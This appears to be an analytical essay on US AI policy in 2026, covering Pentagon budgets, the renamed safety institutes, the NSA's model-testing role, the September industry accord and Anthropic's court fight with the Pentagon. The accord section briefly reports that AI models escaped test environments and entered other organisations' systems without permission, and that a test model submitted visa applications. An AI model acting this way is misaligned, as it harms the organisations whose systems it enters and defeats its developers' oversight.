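In 2026 the leading AI companies raise far more from investors and customers than any government has offered them, so security institutions can't gain control of AI simply by paying for it. The Army gained control of the atomic bomb that way, but American scientists in 1940 needed the government's money. Security institutions have mostly sought early access to the AI companies' models and the right to use them on their own terms.

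### Defense money and private money

The Pentagon's AI spending is hard to add up because its budgets mix AI with drones and ordinary software, and the intelligence agencies publish only their total budgets. The largest visible increase is still a request. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the office had $225.9 million the year before. The request would probably account for about two-fifths of the planned growth in Pentagon research spending in 2027.

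Much of this money may never arrive. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare majority of the Senate pass certain budget bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of one-time defense requests of all kinds into regular funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The committee argues that the armed forces need "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" more than occasional windfalls.

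Warnings about AI risk seem to have had little to do with the request, and the Pentagon would probably have justified it the same way without them. The office took over Replicator, a 2023 program meant to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. According to Defense One (2026), Replicator struggled partly because it lacked a permanent home and consistent funding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth now plans a permanent command for autonomous warfare. An official presenting the budget said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", DefenseScoop (2026) reports. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins with the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

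The armed forces' direct deals with AI developers are much smaller. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The table compares these sums with civilian and private spending.

| Body or program | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | Up to $800 million | Signed in 2025 |
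| Energy Department's Genesis Mission | About $320 million | First large awards, December 2025 |
| Britain's AI safety body | £100 million | Initial funding, 2023 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Set aside by Congress for fiscal 2024 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | About $650 billion | Planned capital spending for 2026, mostly on AI |

The US institute's budget was at most a twentieth of what the Pentagon could pay a single company under one contract. Yet the four technology companies planned to spend more in a week than the total value, in modern dollars, of all the contracts Bush's OSRD ever awarded. A $200 million contract is useful to such a company, but the threat of losing it gives the Pentagon little leverage. The Pentagon needed other powers to impose its terms, and it used one against Anthropic in 2026.

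The order that President Trump signed in November 2025 to create the Genesis Mission directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, data and laboratories so that scientists can use AI in their research. Trump justified the program by a race for technological dominance and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The resemblance is mainly rhetorical, since the order does not direct the department to build superintelligence. The department is also hard to classify because it both runs civilian laboratories and produces the country's nuclear warheads, a combination it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission.

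### The safety institutes

In the clearest case of warnings about AI risk leading to new public money, the money went to a civilian body. In 2023, as researchers and executives were warning that AI could cause human extinction, the British government set up a task force on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month. The British institute belongs to the science ministry, and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Security officials were involved from the start, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the British task force's advisory board.

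The British and American AI safety institutes both changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not on bias or free speech. It stayed in the science ministry, kept its staff and continued to study how people might lose control of AI. The language of security changed the institute's priorities but did not give the armed forces control of it.

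In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the new center also focused mainly on national security. It was to test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Commercial interests and competition with China explain the last two tasks better than warnings about AI do.

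The American center's influence depended on companies bringing it their models to test. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had made it the industry's main contact in the government for voluntary testing. Within two years, an intelligence agency had authority over the most important decision about testing.

### Who sees the most capable models first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organizations, including large technology companies and a bank, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This meant a private company decided which organizations could protect themselves first. Epoch AI, a research group, later judged from public evidence that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws,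 but was less sure that it was an advance in finding them. In June Anthropic released a comparable model to the public, with safeguards.

The warning quickly reached the White House. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order Trump signed on June 2 as an attempt to improve the country's defenses after models like Mythos revealed alarming vulnerabilities. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) calls it a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. Of all the federal changes of 2026, this order has the strongest evidence of being prompted by a warning about AI, but the warning was about what people could do with a model, not about a model escaping human control.

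Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop secret tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

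The NSA director has to consult several other officials, but NIST, which houses the civilian center, has only an advisory role in designing the system. The choice of the NSA is understandable, since it employs some of the world's best hackers and can keep the results secret. But secrecy also makes its judgments hard to challenge, because developers learn the test results only "as appropriate" and outside researchers may never see them. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so a month of private access to a powerful hacking model could help it attack as well as defend.

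Companies still decide most of what the government learns. They can decline to take part, and the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The order also counts the 30 days back from a planned release. A company that keeps a model for its own research has no release date, so the order gives it little reason to show the model to anyone. Yet Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks most feared an automated AI researcher working inside a company.

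An earlier draft asked for access 90 days before release, rather than 30. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but canceled the event, saying that the United States was ahead of China and the order might "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Companies had also complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *Politico* called the reduction a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

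Each explanation accounts for a different part of the result. The warning about hacking brought the subject to Trump's attention, while lobbying and the fear of losing to China reduced what the government asked of companies in the order. The signed order still gave the NSA its new authority, which placed very little burden on the industry.

### The accord of September 2026

Over the following months, several companies disclosed accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached the internet from what were meant to be test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported similar incidents.

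On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a separate internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then examine the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

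This is similar to how a public company checks its accounts, except that financial auditors work to legal standards and executives can go to prison for false accounts. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

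The recent accidents seem to have influenced the accord's wording, because it includes a clause that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The accord is therefore a response to loss of control, if only on a small scale. But it doesn't amount to restraint, because any signer can stop complying and the government accepted no limits on its own use of AI. The administration had also made its preference plain when the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

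### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, leads it. The other three named leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

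Security officials thus hold two of the four leading posts, including the chair. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the intelligence director now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, well outside the job's usual scope. But Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of financial markets, during Trump's first term, and he had run the intelligence office for only about two months. Trump may have chosen him because he was a trusted regulator, not because he headed the intelligence agencies.

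Trump tasked the Super Intelligence Force with ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). His announcement also mentioned protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives, but described no particular danger. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. By comparison, the National Defense Research Committee had money and could sign contracts within weeks of Vannevar Bush's meeting with Roosevelt.

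The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

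The force had already dealt with its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning carried no legal penalty, but companies that want government contracts, export licenses and datacenter permits have reason to listen to officials who report directly to the president.

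The force's most important early decision may be how companies share information with the government. Michael is to build a system through which they give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In the United States, pilots report their mistakes to a program run by NASA, a civilian agency that can't punish them. This arrangement is used because people report more when the recipient has no power over them. By contrast, Michael's department buys from some of the companies that will report to it and is in a legal battle with another.

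### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract dating from July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude, the company's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

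The phrase "all lawful purposes" covers much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude, because the law doesn't prohibit it. American agencies can, for instance, buy commercial data about people's movements without a warrant, and a capable model could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. No American law bans autonomous weapons either. A Pentagon directive sets out how much human judgment they require, but the Pentagon can change it.

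When the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk. The designation bars the armed forces from using Claude and contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI said its agreement respected similar principles on surveillance and weapons. Whatever its terms, the deal showed that a company could not enforce a limit alone while a competitor was ready to take its place.

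Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a risk under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. She said the government was free not to buy from Anthropic but seemed to be punishing it for public criticism, according to DW. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that she ruled for the company in August. Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, which was true because the other designation remained in force.

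On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. They held that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

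The Pentagon had a reasonable point that a commander can't depend on software that may refuse an order during an operation, and that voters did not choose Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But it could have met this need by canceling the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use in their defense work. Securitization theory predicts something like this, since the Pentagon used a security label to justify a measure that ordinary purchasing rules would not have required.

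Anthropic's founders had warned about the dangers of AI for years before the dispute, and had accepted military work partly because they wanted democracies to stay ahead of China. This helped bring their model into classified systems. When they tried to keep some limits on its use, the military treated the limits themselves as the security risk. The scientists at Chicago had a similar experience in 1945, although Anthropic, unlike them, could go to court and still had other customers.

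In June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a new national security memorandum says that no company may "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. Agencies must also quickly bring in models from several companies so that no supplier becomes indispensable. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies to put their models on its classified networks, which will make it easy to replace any company that objects to a use.

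### Limits on rivals

The strongest binding limits based on national security arguments apply to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips there, mainly because the chips could help China's armed forces. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

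These controls predate ChatGPT and the public statements about extinction, so the statements can't have caused them. Some people who fear AI support the controls for the reason Aschenbrenner gives, that a lead allows time for safety work. But the United States has not committed to using the time that way, and its companies have bought the chips and built as fast as they could.

The controls have also been vulnerable to commercial pressure. In 2025 Trump let NVIDIA sell China a weaker chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December he announced that it could sell a much stronger one for 25 percent. NVIDIA had argued for months that the bans only helped its Chinese competitors. These deals suggest that the government did not regard the chips as a matter of survival.

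### Limits at home

Binding rules for American developers have come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028, making one of the accord's voluntary layers mandatory.

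Warnings about AI risk prompted these laws more directly than they prompted any federal action. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, if the harm could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The laws treat AI as a risk to manage, in Corry's sense, without naming an enemy. They gave security institutions no money or authority, and Californian companies send their incident reports to the state's emergency services office, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

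But the laws are mild. None forbids a company from building a more capable model, and a developer can mostly comply by describing its precautions and following them. The laws also cannot limit what the Pentagon or the NSA does. In 2024, after heavy lobbying by technology companies, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill that would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut a model down.

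The federal government has tried to remove even these limits. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified this new role for the department by citing national rivalry, arguing that American companies need freedom from burdensome rules to win the AI race. The industry had been asking for a single national standard for years.

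Limits on the armed forces' use of AI have become looser or less certain. Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, in which he told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The administration promises never to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but which surveillance is unlawful depends on laws that Congress wrote before such systems existed.

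The only proposal that would clearly stop American developers is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a ban in a Senate speech in early December 2026. He was using the language of securitization to argue for a limit. The bill would give authority to the new civilian department and would not benefit the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Congress has not passed it, and Sanders, unlike Meselson, has so far found no ally in the White House.
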